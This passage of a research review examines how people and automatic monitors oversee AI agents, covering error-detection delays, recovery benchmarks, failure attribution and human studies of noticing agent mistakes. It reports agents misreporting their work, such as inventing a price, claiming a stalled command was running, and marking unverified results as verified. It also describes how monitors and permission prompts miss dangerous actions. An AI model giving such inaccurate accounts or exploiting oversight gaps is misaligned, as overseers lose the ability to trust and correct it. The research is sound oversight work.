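Hu and colleagues labelled 619 failures in this way, and in 602 of them the error became explicit in the recording. They report a median delay of 17 steps, and 78.1% of the errors surfaced at least three steps after the root cause. The error surfaced only at the final step in 361 of the 602 failures (60.0%).

An overseer who intervenes only when something on the screen is visibly wrong could interrupt at most 241 of the 619 failures (39%) before the final step, even with perfect attention. In the rest, she would learn no more by watching live than by watching the recording afterwards. In most of these failures, a training method such as RLIF, which penalizes the last action before a takeover, would penalize the wrong step however fast she reacted.

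The 60.0% figure includes some errors that could hardly have surfaced earlier. Termination errors, in which the agent stopped too soon or ran out of steps, make up 23.5% of the root causes, or about 145 failures. Even if all of them were among the 361, at least 216 errors of other kinds would still have surfaced only at the end.

The delay also depends on what counts as a sign of an error. In the tax-return case, the page listed both the 2023 and 2024 returns when the agent opened the wrong one at step 24. An overseer who compared the click with the instruction could have objected without waiting for a contradiction. Planning and perception errors like this one account for 57.3% of the root causes, while misplaced clicks, typing mistakes and other execution errors account for 19.1%. An overseer would therefore usually have to check the agent's decisions as well as its clicks. Later experiments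 in this report test how well people notice such errors.

Other failures are easy to spot. One agent tried to type a command, but nothing reached the terminal. The prompt stayed empty, yet the agent kept reporting that the command was still running and waited 96 times in a row until it ran out of steps. Almost anyone watching could have ended that run early.

### Taking over 0 to 25 steps after the mistake

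The test set contains 2,250 states from 100 tasks. The agent that takes over receives the task and the history, with no warning that anything is wrong, and can take up to 100 more steps. In the main test, each agent continues its own failed runs. Hu and colleagues measure two outcomes:

- *Awareness* is the share of runs in which the agent recognises a problem in the earlier work. Another language model judges this from the agent's first three passages of reasoning.
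- *Full recovery* is the share of states from which the agent completes the whole task in at least one of three runs. A passage in the appendix speaks of all three runs instead, so these figures should not be compared with success rates for single runs.

Of the six models, Hu and colleagues reached GPT 5.5, Kimi-K3 and Claude Opus 4.8 through online services and ran OpenCUA-72B, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B and EvoCUA-32B on local servers. Newer models exist, so the scores may understate what agents can do now. The last column gives success on the original MyPCBench tasks from a clean start.

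| Agent | States | Awareness, lowest to highest | Full recovery, depth 0 | Depth 20 | Depth 25 | Clean start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.5 | 69 | 16.2–32.3% | 20.1% | 25.5% | 18.9% | 85.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 139 | 18.8–44.0% | 0.0% | 7.7% | 0.0% | 68.9% |
| Kimi-K3 | 175 | 7.8–18.5% | 11.6% | 23.1% | 9.1% | 66.9% |
| EvoCUA-32B | 613 | 21.8–32.7% | 6.4% | 4.6% | 2.3% | 18.1% |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 571 | 14.3–25.8% | 1.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 9.2% |
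| OpenCUA-72B | 683 | 14.1–26.1% | 0.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 5.1% |

Across all agents and depths, awareness never exceeded 44.0% and full recovery never exceeded 25.5%. Strong agents were not reliably better at noticing their own mistakes. Kimi-K3 completed two thirds of the original tasks but noticed fewer errors than OpenCUA-72B, which completed one in twenty. The two agents faced different errors, and the ones a strong agent still makes may be those it is bad at noticing, so this result doesn't mean that OpenCUA-72B is the better checker.

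For the same reason, the table doesn't show which agents are better at recovery. When ReRail-35B-A3B took over at depth 0, it fully recovered 16.6% of Kimi-K3's failures, 12.7% of EvoCUA-32B's and 4.7% of Qwen3.5-35B-A3B's. The same model took over each time, so the differences come from the failures it was given.

The highest scores also rest on few cases. GPT 5.5 has 69 states over six depths, or about 12 per depth, so a single state changes the score at that depth by roughly nine percentage points. Claude Opus 4.8's 7.7% would match one success in 13.

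Between depths 20 and 25, the screenshot of the root cause drops out of the agent's view. Awareness rose for four of the six agents between these depths, while full recovery fell for all four that had recovered anything at depth 20. Hu and colleagues suggest that the consequences of an error become easier to see as they spread, while its cause becomes harder to trace. This is plausible, but GPT 5.5's gain in awareness was 4.8 points, which is less than one state's share of the score.

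The set of failures also differs by depth. ReRail omits a depth for a failed run if the run ended before reaching it or if the error had already become explicit, so the number of states falls from 602 at depth 0 to 231 at depth 25. The deepest takeovers therefore include only errors that stayed hidden for at least 25 steps. In most of the tests, the agent had no explicit sign of the error, unlike the overseer in the sales example, who took over because two totals disagreed.

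An earlier benchmark gives more consistent evidence that waiting makes recovery less likely. In *Recovering Policy-Induced Errors*, Bu, Liu and colleagues (2026) restarted shorter desktop tasks 0, 1, 3 and 5 steps after the root cause, using 1,216 test cases. GPT 5.1 completed 23.4% of the tasks when restarted after 0 steps, 16.5% after 1, 13.1% after 3 and 11.2% after 5. Ten other agents lost between 38% and 75% of their initial success rate over the same five steps. Bu and colleagues suggest that success falls because the computer's state is further from the goal and because the longer faulty history misleads the agent. A person who takes over faces the first problem too, because there is more to undo.

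### Noticing an error is not enough

Agents were only slightly more likely to succeed in runs where they noticed the error. Averaged over the six agents, the success rate was 15.6% in those runs and 12.2% in the others. The difference was in the same direction for every agent but never exceeded 6.3 percentage points. Some of the difference may be because errors that are easy to notice are also easier to fix. According to Hu and colleagues, agents often identified a problem but left the wrong data in place or repaired only some of the consequences.

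The appendix includes a version of the test that does warn the agent. The notice says that the earlier steps contain one or more serious errors and asks the agent to find and fix them, without giving their location or type. Hu and colleagues print only the wording of this notice, with no scores for agents that received it, so it is still unclear how much such a warning would help.

They did use more specific hints to produce training data. Qwen3.5-35B-A3B took over failed runs with a hint that named the faulty step. If eight attempts failed, the next hint added the observation that contradicted the agent, and after eight more failures a third hint listed the affected data. If that didn't work either, a stronger teacher model made one attempt. The final check accepted 8,577 of the recoveries.

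The cost table lists 3,350 attempts by the teacher. If that count is complete, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B must have produced at least 5,200 of the recoveries itself. Without hints, the same model almost never completed a task from one of its own failed states. This suggests that knowing where the mistake lies helps a weak agent a great deal, but the comparison doesn't measure how much hints help, because the model had up to 24 attempts per state when producing the recoveries and the paper gives no success rate. A careful reviewer can tell the agent where the mistake lies, but an overseer who only reacts to a symptom may not know.

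### Training on recoveries

Hu and colleagues removed the hints and fine-tuned Qwen3.5-35B-A3B on the 8,577 recoveries to produce ReRail-35B-A3B. In each example, the model sees the task and the faulty history but is trained to produce only the recovery that follows, so it isn't trained to copy the mistake.

As a control, the researchers trained the same model on successful runs from the same workflows, using the same total amount of text, to check whether more practice on the same kind of task would have helped just as much. The table gives percentages, and its first three results columns are averages over all takeover depths on Qwen3.5-35B-A3B's own failures. Odysseys is a separate set of tasks on live websites.

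| Training data | Awareness | Requirements met | Full recovery | MyPCBench, clean start | Odysseys, clean start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.9 | 5.0 | 0.2 | 9.2 | 24.1 |
| Successful runs | 23.6 | 10.7 | 0.3 | 13.8 | 28.4 |
| Recoveries | 35.2 | 16.1 | 1.9 | 24.5 | 34.9 |

Recoveries raised awareness about four times as much as successful runs did. They also helped more on tasks that started without inherited errors, including the unfamiliar websites, presumably because an agent that starts from scratch soon makes its own mistakes. Full recovery remained rare, at 1.9%.

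This experiment is some of the clearest evidence that data from failed states can teach an agent things that successful runs don't. But the control is imperfect because it can include only workflows that some agent completed unaided, while hints and repeated attempts could produce recoveries on harder ones. The experiment also used only one base model.

All these recoveries came from rewound runs. A model supplied the corrections, and software also supplied the labels for the training set. The result is therefore no reason to prefer a live takeover to a rewind.

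### Finding the faulty step in a finished log

Rewinding a failed run requires knowing which step to return to. An ordinary office has no gold lineage, so a reviewer or a program has to find the mistake in the log. Researchers call this *failure attribution*, and two benchmarks from 2025 are common starting points.

Who&When contains 184 failed runs by teams of language-model agents answering research questions. People labelled the agent responsible for each failure and the decisive step, which is the earliest error whose correction would have made the run succeed. Algorithms assembled the teams for 126 of the runs, which average about nine steps. The other 58 come from a hand-built team and average about 52 steps. *CatchBench* (2026) describes AgentErrorBench as containing 200 expert-labelled failures from simulated household tasks, general research questions and an artificial online shop.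 The diagnostic method published with AgentErrorBench takes complete failed runs as input, so it is a form of end-of-run review.

Naming the agent responsible for a failure was much easier than finding the step where it went wrong. According to *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026), GPT-4o named the right agent in 59.8% of the hand-built runs but the right step in only 6.9%. A team has far fewer agents than a log has steps, so a vague impression can be enough to pick the right agent.

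*DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports the highest recent score, 52.7% of the steps on the full benchmark. With the same underlying model, the three methods published with Who&When reached 17.9% by reading the whole log at once, 27.2% by judging one step at a time, and 31.5% by repeatedly halving the log. DeFA first maps which earlier results each step used, then traces suspicious results back to their source and forward to their effects. In one run, an agent retrieved a correct table of film rankings at step 12, another overlooked a film in it at step 16, and the team gave the wrong count at step 19. DeFA correctly picked step 16.

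Accuracy drops on longer runs. *CoLFA* (Luo, Ling and Fang, 2026) found the right step in 54.8% of the short Who&When runs but only 29.3% of the long ones. The method was also given the correct final answer to each question, which a reviewer often doesn't have.

*LongRCA Bench* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) is a harder test, with 1,140 failures averaging 156 recorded steps. Half of the runs continued for at least 48 steps after the root cause. The best method found the exact step in 24.1% of cases and came within five steps in 37.4%. A reviewer who began with the guessed step and the five steps on either side would find the mistake there a little more than a third of the time. In November, Luo, Ling and Fang reached 23.6% on the same runs with a different underlying model.

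| Benchmark | Source of the errors | Average steps | High recent score for the exact step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who&When | The agents themselves | 22 | 52.7% (Deng and colleagues) |
| LongRCA Bench | The agents themselves | 156 | 24.1% (Zhang and colleagues) |
| TraceElephant | The agents themselves | 27 | 27.1% (*RecordRoute*) |
| Who&When Pro, text runs | Planted by researchers | 6 | 90.9% (*RecordRoute*) |

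The last two rows come from *RecordRoute*, in which Duan, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a simple program to rank steps by their words and word fragments. According to *ReCast* (2026), researchers build Who&When Pro by inserting an error into each of a set of successful runs and keeping only the runs that then fail, so they know the cause with unusual certainty. But a planted error may leave recognisable wording, and guessing is easier among six steps than among 27, so the 90.9% shouldn't be taken as the accuracy to expect on an agent's own mistakes.

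People also disagree about which step is to blame. When two annotators independently labelled the same run for LongRCA Bench, they chose the same step in 40.3% of pairs, and in 38.1% their choices were more than 20 steps apart. Experts later settled the disagreements. A method that misses the official step may sometimes have chosen one that a careful person would defend, and a reviewer who labels long runs alone will sometimes pick a step that others would reject.

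Diagnoses can be useful even when they are often wrong. Deng and colleagues gave DeFA's diagnoses to a program that turns lessons from past runs into written instructions for an agent. Accuracy on later tasks was 6 to 15 percentage points higher than with the program's usual process. This improvement came from reviewing finished runs, without anyone taking over or demonstrating the right action.

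### Where errors enter, and the evidence against them

*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, November 2026) traced 95 failed runs from the first fault to the final failure, including 88 runs from Who&When. The median first fault entered 18% of the way through the run. In 37 of the 88 Who&When runs, it entered before the step that human annotators had labeled decisive, usually because a plan or a list of facts already contained the wrong assumption. The records of another 34 of the 95 runs contained a second fault with an independent cause, a complication that ReRail's repaired histories exclude.

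A language model made these labels, and no human annotators checked them. They match the human labels to within one step in 59% of the Who&When runs. Many of the runs are also short, so "18% of the way through" often means the second step.

In 68 of the 95 runs (72%), the log contained evidence that contradicted the error before the run failed. The agents acted on it in only seven. In 41 runs, an agent received the evidence but never mentioned it, and in 19, an agent acknowledged it and carried on. For example, one verifier noted that some distances were "simulated" but still reported the gyms as verified.

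This is compatible with Hu and colleagues' finding that most errors surface only at the final step, because the two studies count different things on different tasks. Wang and colleagues count any contradicting information, which was already present when the fault entered in 32 of the 68 runs. Hu and colleagues record when the error itself becomes explicit. An overseer who checks claims against their sources may therefore catch errors long before one who waits for something to look wrong.

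The same study casts doubt on some of the Who&When labels. In 26 of the 58 hand-built runs, a content filter at the model provider crashed the agent that coordinated the team. In 25 of these, the surrounding software then produced a final answer that no agent had given, yet in 21 of them the label attributes the failure to an agent other than the coordinator. Low scores on this part of the benchmark may be partly due to questionable labels.

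Wang and colleagues also judged whether restoring the agent's state to just before the fault would have been enough to save the run. They thought it would in 35 of the 95 runs, though they did not rerun any of them. In 56, the fault lay in the plan, the task description or the rule for when to stop. The restored agent would probably have repeated it unless someone also changed what the agent was trying to do.

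## Experiments on whether people notice an agent's errors

In many of the recorded failures, the log contained evidence of the error, but the agent carried on. Takeover and review both depend on a person noticing such errors. Several research groups have measured how often people do, by giving them an agent whose work was sometimes wrong. Some participants oversaw the agent live, and others judged its finished work.

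### Free to take over, but busy elsewhere

Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, ran three studies on Magentic-UI, the Microsoft prototype described earlier. Each had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company. Only the first study tested live oversight. Participants could take over the agent's browser at any time. To encourage multitasking, the researchers had them run three tasks at once:

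- Put a Hawaiian pizza from a particular restaurant in the shopping cart.
- Find all the tuna appetizers on a cooking website and save them to a file.
- Work out how much a family of four would save on four visits to an aquarium by buying annual passes instead of day tickets.

Excluding attempts that ran out of time or hit technical problems, the result was wrong in one of nine pizza attempts, five of ten recipe attempts, and ten of twelve aquarium attempts. In six of the aquarium attempts, the agent couldn't find the youth price and made one up. Three of the six participants noticed, but none of those three reached the right answer. The agent also assumed that the family lived outside Washington State, and residency affects the price. Two participants noticed this assumption, one because the agent brought it up and the other because they happened to be looking at the right moment.

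Some participants saw a warning sign but did not act on it. One noticed that the agent was not on the aquarium's official website and decided to trust it anyway. In the failed pizza order, the participant believed the log, which listed three added items, although the cart held only two.

The Magentic-UI study had no comparison group without the takeover controls, so it can't show how much they helped. It does show that people who have the controls may not watch closely enough to use them, since eight of the twelve participants wanted to leave the slow agent running and come back later. The software developers in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) behaved similarly, giving agents small tasks and either glancing at the work in progress or looking only at the result. Four of the Magentic-UI participants asked for a way to rewind and correct, meaning to return to a faulty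 step, change it and continue from there.

### Better displays of a finished run

In the other two Magentic-UI studies, the agent had already finished, and participants judged whether its answer was right. The second study tried three summaries, which the researchers made by hand and linked to annotated screenshots:

- The *flowchart* showed the agent's main actions in order.
- The *citation* display justified the answer in a short text, with underlined phrases that opened the supporting screenshots.
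- The *specification* left out the order of events. It listed the requirements the answer had to meet, each ticked or unticked, and the assumptions the agent had made.

| Display | Wrong answers judged correctly | Right answers judged correctly | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 92% | 391 s |
| Citation | 52% | 83% | 390 s |
| Specification | 65% | 100% | 525 s |

Each display had its own three tasks, so some of the differences may come from the tasks. But the flowchart may have done worst because the steps it showed looked reasonable, which is the reason participants often gave for accepting a wrong answer. A flowchart of the failed sales quote would show the agent opening a contract, copying the figures and writing a letter. A competent person would take the same steps, but the agent opened the wrong contract.

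For the third study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues combined the specification with the full log. Clicking a requirement scrolled to the relevant passage and screenshot, and a symbol marked each requirement as met, unknown or contradicted. Twelve new participants each judged four answers with this display and four with a copy of the existing Magentic-UI log. Half the answers were wrong, and participants had about five minutes per answer.

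The paper reports the differences as *Hedges' g*, which divides the difference between two averages by the typical spread of the individual results and applies a small correction for sample size. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. When participants correctly rejected a wrong answer, they took 271 seconds on average with the old display and 230 with the new one. Dividing the 41-second difference by the spread of about 62 seconds gives 0.67, which the correction reduces to 0.65. The result is written as −0.65 because the time went down.

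| Measure | Old display | New display | Hedges' g | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time to reject a wrong answer | 271 s | 230 s | −0.65 | −1.54 to 0.12 |
| Time, all answers | 233 s | 221 s | −0.29 | −1.95 to 1.26 |
| Accuracy, all answers | 73% | 77% | 0.18 | −0.52 to 0.94 |
| Confidence after accepting a wrong answer (1–7) | 3.6 | 4.8 | 0.85 | 0.01 to 1.88 |

With so few participants, the intervals are wide, and only the one for confidence excludes zero. The published averages imply that participants caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with each display. The four-point gain in accuracy comes entirely from two right answers that people rejected with the old display. With the new display, people caught errors faster but caught no more of them, and they were more confident when they missed one.

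The ticks may partly explain the result. The researchers based the display on the agent's own account, so if the agent wrongly claimed to have met a requirement, participants saw a green tick beside it. In the sales example, "uses the current contract" could have had a tick. Participants could also use the browser freely, and many did the task themselves. That may have made the results for the two displays more similar, and few people would do the same in everyday work.

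### Checks that could not expose the error

*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) examined more closely what people do when they check an agent's work. Its 36 participants, aged 19 to 35 and mostly intermediate Python programmers, each completed six short tasks with a coding agent. The agent wrote its code straight into the file, and participants could then read it, edit it, run it or ask the agent about it. They were therefore reviewing finished work, which they could correct before handing it in.

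Participants also had to get the code through a set of automatic checks, which the instructions said covered only basic functionality. Everyone did two tasks of each kind:

- The agent's code was correct.
- The code had a silent flaw, which broke a requirement but passed the checks.
- The code had a visible flaw, which failed the checks and came with a comment that explained the problem.

People readily spotted the visible flaws, which was nearly unavoidable because a task didn't end until the checks passed. They fixed only 28 of the 71 silent flaws with a recorded outcome (39%). On 34 of the 43 they missed (79%), they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5. The fix rate varied widely by flaw, from 8% on one task to 75% on another, so 39% is a poor estimate for coding errors in general. Beginners fixed 17% of the silent flaws, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%.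 Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference.

Most of the people who missed a flaw had looked for one. In one task, the agent had to total a customer's charges, and its code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the supplied example would not reveal this, and neither would a test with a cancelled charge. A charge followed by an equal refund would, because the total should be zero. Dissanayake and colleagues traced how far each of the 71 attempts got:

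| Stage | Attempts |
|---|---|
| Made any check beyond the compulsory ones | 65 |
| Tested a risk specific to the task | 40 |
| Produced evidence that exposed the flaw | 35 |
| Recognised the flaw from that evidence | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

Participants fixed the other two flaws without a targeted test. In 29 of the 43 misses, they relied on the compulsory checks or took a generic step, such as asking the agent to "check" its code. In five more, they misread evidence that was on the screen. A reviewer who only has to confirm that checks took place would approve most of this work.

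After the first three tasks, participants saw how their solutions had done. They fixed 51% of the silent flaws in the second round, compared with 28% in the first. They were no more likely to make extra checks, but they chose better checks and interpreted the results better. The feedback or the practice may have caused the improvement. Their confidence hardly changed.

### Gaze, typing and heart rate

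If a system could detect that an overseer had stopped paying attention, it could alert her, or at least avoid recording her silence as approval. Participants in the same study therefore wore eye-tracking glasses and a watch that measured heart and breathing signals.

When participants fixed a silent flaw, their eyes settled on an average of 147 points per minute, compared with 167 when they missed one, and moved shorter distances between points. But this comparison mixes different people. Among the sixteen participants who fixed one silent flaw and missed the other, the difference in distance disappeared, and their eyes settled on about seven more points per minute on the flaw they fixed. An alarm for missed flaws based on the overall averages could therefore go off for these participants on the flaw they fixed.

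The physiological measures were even less useful. The pulse signal from the glasses was too noisy to analyse. The watch's measurements did not differ between the three kinds of task, or between flaws that people fixed and flaws they missed. Physical arousal fell slowly over the session, perhaps because participants were getting used to the laboratory.

Simple measures, such as time on task and time without typing, did better. Participants spent 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the silent flaw and 5.8 where they missed it, though the repair itself must account for some of the difference. They also spent more of their time not typing when they fixed the flaw (62%, against 43% when they missed it), presumably because they were reading and thinking, so a program that treated pauses in typing as inattention would often be wrong.

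### One dangerous command among many prompts

The errors described so far took some effort to find, but in the largest experiment the danger was written on the screen. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a trial in which 1,053 paid professional testers used the company's coding agent in an environment built for the study. The agent asked for permission before running commands, and the tester had to answer before it could proceed. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one request with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what.

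Only 143 of the testers (13.6%) refused the command. A classifier that reviews each action in place of the person blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). It stopped 800 that testers had approved and missed six that testers had refused. Using both would have blocked 943, about half a percentage point more than the classifier alone. Simon Willison, a software developer and blogger, pointed out that the classifier still let through 11%.

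Anthropic was testing its own product and published the result to explain why it was making the automatic check the default. The testers weren't protecting their own files and may have correctly assumed that nothing could go wrong. Anthropic doesn't report how many harmless commands the check would have blocked in the trial, and a check that blocked everything would score 100%. These are reasons to doubt that 13.6% applies to a developer working on her own project, but they don't explain why people missed so much when they knew they were being evaluated.

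Testers also refused fewer dangerous commands as sessions went on, stopping about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The automatic check's rate stayed level. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so these figures compare different people and don't show how one person changes while tiring. Some of the drop could come from fast workers, who reach the fiftieth prompt sooner and may also read less. Still, we would expect a fall of this size if people stop reading prompts that have always been harmless.

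*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) argues that asking for approval more often can make an agent less safe. Its evidence comes from a model of reviewer fatigue, not a study of people, but the trial's figures show how this could happen. Suppose one gate requires approval for only a few actions, including 60% of the dangerous ones. A fresh overseer who stops 17% of those prevents about 10% of all dangerous actions. If a second gate requires approval for every action, an overseer who has already answered 50 prompts stops 5% of the dangerous ones.

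The coding study suggests that seeing a failure can briefly restore attention. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent flaws that came directly after a visible one, but one of 11 when one correct task came in between. Only six people were in the second group, and Dissanayake and colleagues call the result suggestive. If it holds up, people overseeing a fairly reliable agent will usually be at their least attentive when an error occurs, because most errors will follow a run of good work.

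### Live oversight and review on the same errors

| Experiment | When people looked | Errors they caught |
|---|---|---|
| Magentic-UI, first study | Live, with three tasks running | 3 of 6 invented prices |
| Magentic-UI, second study | After the run | 36 of 69 judgments of wrong answers |
| Magentic-UI, third study | After the run | 26 of 48 judgments of wrong answers |
| Anthropic | Live, before each command | 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands |
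| Dissanayake and colleagues | After each piece of code | 28 of 71 silent flaws |

In all of these experiments, people could stop or reject the faulty work but often didn't. In the two that recorded confidence, people who missed an error were often fairly confident. We can't tell from the table whether live oversight or review is better, because the errors, tasks and participants all differ. None of the three groups of researchers gave the same errors to people who could take over during the run and to people who reviewed it afterwards.

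The closest experiment with human participants is in *When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2025). Its 48 participants supervised a simulated agent that shopped online, edited images and played a cooking game. The agent stopped at scheduled points to ask the participant to confirm its work so far in one condition, and asked only at the end in the other. Each task had two versions, with different content but the error at the same step. When participants found an error, they marked the first wrong step, and the agent redid everything from there.

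The stopping points came from a mathematical model that compares the time each check takes with the work it might save. The shopping task had eight steps, each taking the agent 20 seconds to redo. If step 2 is wrong and the participant finds out at the end, the agent has to redo seven steps, which takes 140 seconds. A check after step 4 would reduce that to three steps, or 60 seconds. If the error is at step 8, the check after step 4 takes a few seconds and saves no work.

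Scheduled checks reduced the average time by 13.5%, from 265 to 229 seconds. They reduced it by about 29% when the error came early and 2% when it came in the middle, but increased it by 4.5% when the error came late. Each confirmation was 38% quicker because there was less to review. Of the 48 participants, 39 preferred scheduled checks.

But these results are about time and preference, and participants spent most of the time waiting for the agent. They didn't choose when to step in, whereas they would in a free takeover. The model also assumes that every step before a confirmed one is correct. People who accept 11 of 24 wrong answers would sometimes confirm a faulty step, and might then skip that part of the run when looking for the error.

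Recordings could show identical errors to people who watch an agent work and people who review its finished run. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), a study of manipulative web designs, participants oversaw an agent by watching a video of it at work. The study counted letting the video play as approval and skipping ahead as an objection. It compared this with having people do the tasks themselves, but a second group could have reviewed the finished run instead.

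In *ReplayRCA*, Canale and Soulis (2026) did make the direct comparison, with AI models as the overseers. They collected 62 failed runs by agents in the simulated back office of an online shop. As a reviewer, a model saw the whole run, knew that it had failed, and could replace one action at any step. As a live supervisor, it saw the run unfold and could replace one action, but only immediately before an irreversible step such as a refund. It didn't know how the run would end, and 25 successful runs were mixed in with the failed ones.

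After each replacement, the original agent continued from that point five times. The correction's score is the agent's success rate in those runs minus its success rate when it repeated its original action. If the agent succeeds five times out of five with the correction and once out of five without it, the correction scores 80 points.

| Model | Score as reviewer | Score as live supervisor |
|---|---|---|
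| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 47.1 | 45.5 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 45.2 | 30.6 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 37.1 | 32.9 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 32.3 | 35.5 |

Only GPT-6.1 Sol's difference is larger than chance would explain. It intervened in all 62 failing runs and only three of the successful ones, but often too early. In 40% of the failing runs, it acted before the step it had picked when reviewing the finished run, and it usually made the agent read another document instead of correcting the pending action. The agent could then still make the same mistake.

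The comparison favours review in two ways. The reviewer knew that something had gone wrong, while the people judging Magentic-UI's answers had to work that out. Replaying the run also undid any refunds the agent had already issued, so a late correction could score as well as a timely one. A real shop couldn't count on reversing those refunds.

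## Automatic monitors that decide when to pause an agent

An overseer who decides for herself when to take over has to watch every run, and she may still miss the error. Developers therefore also build automatic monitors, which can check every step of many runs at once and pause an agent when it needs her. Until then, she can do other work or oversee several agents. Some monitors also correct the agent, so that she is rarely needed.

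### Needless pauses and missed failures

A monitor can pause a run that would have succeeded, or let a failing run continue. When failures are rare, even a fairly accurate monitor produces mostly needless pauses. Suppose 50 of an agent's 1,000 runs would fail without help, and the monitor pauses 80% of those and 10% of the others. It would pause 40 runs that would have failed and 95 that would have succeeded.

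| | Would fail | Would succeed |
|---|---|---|
| Paused | 40 | 95 |
| Not paused | 10 | 855 |

Only 40 of the 135 pauses (30%) are justified. The gate may still be worth using. If runs last ten minutes and each pause takes the overseer two, she spends 270 minutes on pauses instead of 10,000 minutes watching. But she misses ten failures. The share of justified pauses also falls as the agent improves. If the agent failed in 20% of runs, two thirds of the same gate's pauses would be justified.

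A monitor that checks every step needs a very low rate of false alarms per step. If it has a 1% chance of pausing needlessly at each of 60 independent steps, it will interrupt 45% of the good runs at least once. Keeping that to 10% requires a rate below 0.18% per step. Developers can move the threshold at which the monitor pauses the agent to get fewer false alarms in exchange for more missed failures, or the reverse. *ASkDAgger*, a 2025 method for teaching robots, adjusts the threshold to track a chosen target, such as the share of failures caught or the share of successes left uninterrupted.

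If a person answers the pause, a false alarm mainly costs her time. If software answers it, a false alarm can ruin a good run. Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026), in *The Intervention Paradox*, express the balance as

change in success rate = p × r − (1 − p) × d

Here *p* is the failure rate without intervention, *r* is the share of failing runs that the intervention rescues, and *d* is the share of successful runs that it spoils. Intervening helps only when *p* is greater than *d*/(*r* + *d*). With *p* at 5% and *r* at 60%, the gate in the example rescues 30 of 1,000 runs. If it spoils 2% of the good runs, it loses 19, for a net gain of 11, but at 4% it loses 38, for a net loss of 8.

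Vasudev and colleagues trained a small model to predict from a partial run whether the agent would fail. Given one failing and one successful example, it rated the failing one more likely to fail about 94% of the time. When it predicted failure, the software either undid the agent's last action and let it try again or added a warning. On a set of research questions, undoing actions lowered one agent's success rate from 64% to 38% and left another's at 70%. Nearly all the harm came from interventions in the first two steps of runs that were going well.

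Better prediction would not have helped much. Even if the software had intervened only in runs that were going to fail, success would have risen by 4 to 8 percentage points. Running each task twice and always picking the better result would have added 7 to 11 points. For tasks that can safely be repeated, this favours judging finished runs over intervening, at least when, as here, the intervention tells the agent that something is wrong but not what.

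### When a robot should ask for help

*ThriftyDAgger* (Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2021) introduced an influential early monitor for robots, which calls the operator if the robot's situation is too novel or too risky.

- *Novelty* is how much five versions of the policy disagree about what to do. Each version learns from a different random sample of the demonstrations, so they tend to agree in familiar situations and diverge in unfamiliar ones. The score is the variance of their proposed actions, much like the one VR-DAgger uses to choose clips from finished runs.
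- *Risk* is one minus the estimated probability that the robot will complete the task from its current state. A separate network learns this estimate from earlier runs, giving slightly less weight to successes that lie further ahead.

The robot's task was to slide a ring over a peg. The risk test is meant for cases such as a ring wedged against the side of the peg, which may look familiar to all five versions of the policy even though the robot could be stuck.

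The operator chooses a budget, such as 1% of steps, and the software sets each threshold so that only 1% of the states visited so far exceed it. Each test has its own 1%, so the two together triggered takeovers at 1.9% of steps. The conditions for handback are stricter, which prevents control from switching back and forth around a single threshold. The policy's proposal must be close to what the operator is doing, and the risk must be below the median for visited states.

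In the user study, ten people each supervised three simulated robots. With the automatic gates, they played a card-matching game until a chime called them to a robot. HG-DAgger instead required them to watch all three robots and decide when to step in. SafeDAgger and LazyDAgger are older gates that predict how far the robot's action will differ from the operator's. LazyDAgger also has a stricter condition for returning control to the robot.

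| Gate | Takeovers | Human steps | Rings placed | Card pairs found | Time in control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HG-DAgger | 10.6 | 198 | 5.1 | Not played | 533 s |
| SafeDAgger | 22.1 | 234 | 3.0 | 17.7 | 448 s |
| LazyDAgger | 10.0 | 220 | 5.1 | 20.9 | 415 s |
| ThriftyDAgger | 7.9 | 179 | 9.2 | 33.0 | 365 s |

Hoque and colleagues define the operator's burden as the number of takeovers multiplied by the sum of the effort of switching and the average length of a takeover. If each switch takes as much effort as ten steps of control, the burden is 455 steps for SafeDAgger, 304 for HG-DAgger and 258 for ThriftyDAgger. The HG-DAgger figure excludes the time the operator spent watching, which was the rest of a 793-second session. That session was longer than the others partly because the software was slow to draw three robots at once.

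Participants rated HG-DAgger and SafeDAgger as more demanding and frustrating than the other two. They found it hard to follow three robots at once, and SafeDAgger kept interrupting the card game, often in situations similar to earlier ones. A gate that pauses the robots too often can therefore be about as unpleasant as constant watching.

In a separate experiment, ThriftyDAgger also trained a better policy, which succeeded in 73 of 100 attempts, compared with 57 for HG-DAgger. But ThriftyDAgger collected about 4,150 corrective actions, while HG-DAgger collected 1,700, so the extra data may explain as much of the gain as the timing of the interventions.

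Cai, Peng and Zhou (2025), in *Robot-Gated Interactive Imitation Learning with Adaptive Intervention Mechanism*, argue that uncertainty is a poor guide to when an expert would step in. In one of their simulated drives, the car ahead turns suddenly and the expert would take over, but an uncertainty score stays below the threshold for requesting help. Later in training, the score still triggers a request on a curve the agent can handle without help.

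Their method, AIM, learns from takeovers instead. An expert watches the first two runs and corrects the agent. For each state in which the expert acted, AIM scores the expert's action −1. It scores the current policy's action +1 if the two actions differ by more than a set amount. A network learns to predict these scores, and training also carries them back to earlier steps, so that the agent can ask for help before it makes a mistake. As the policy learns to act like the expert in a situation, the score there falls and the agent stops asking for help.

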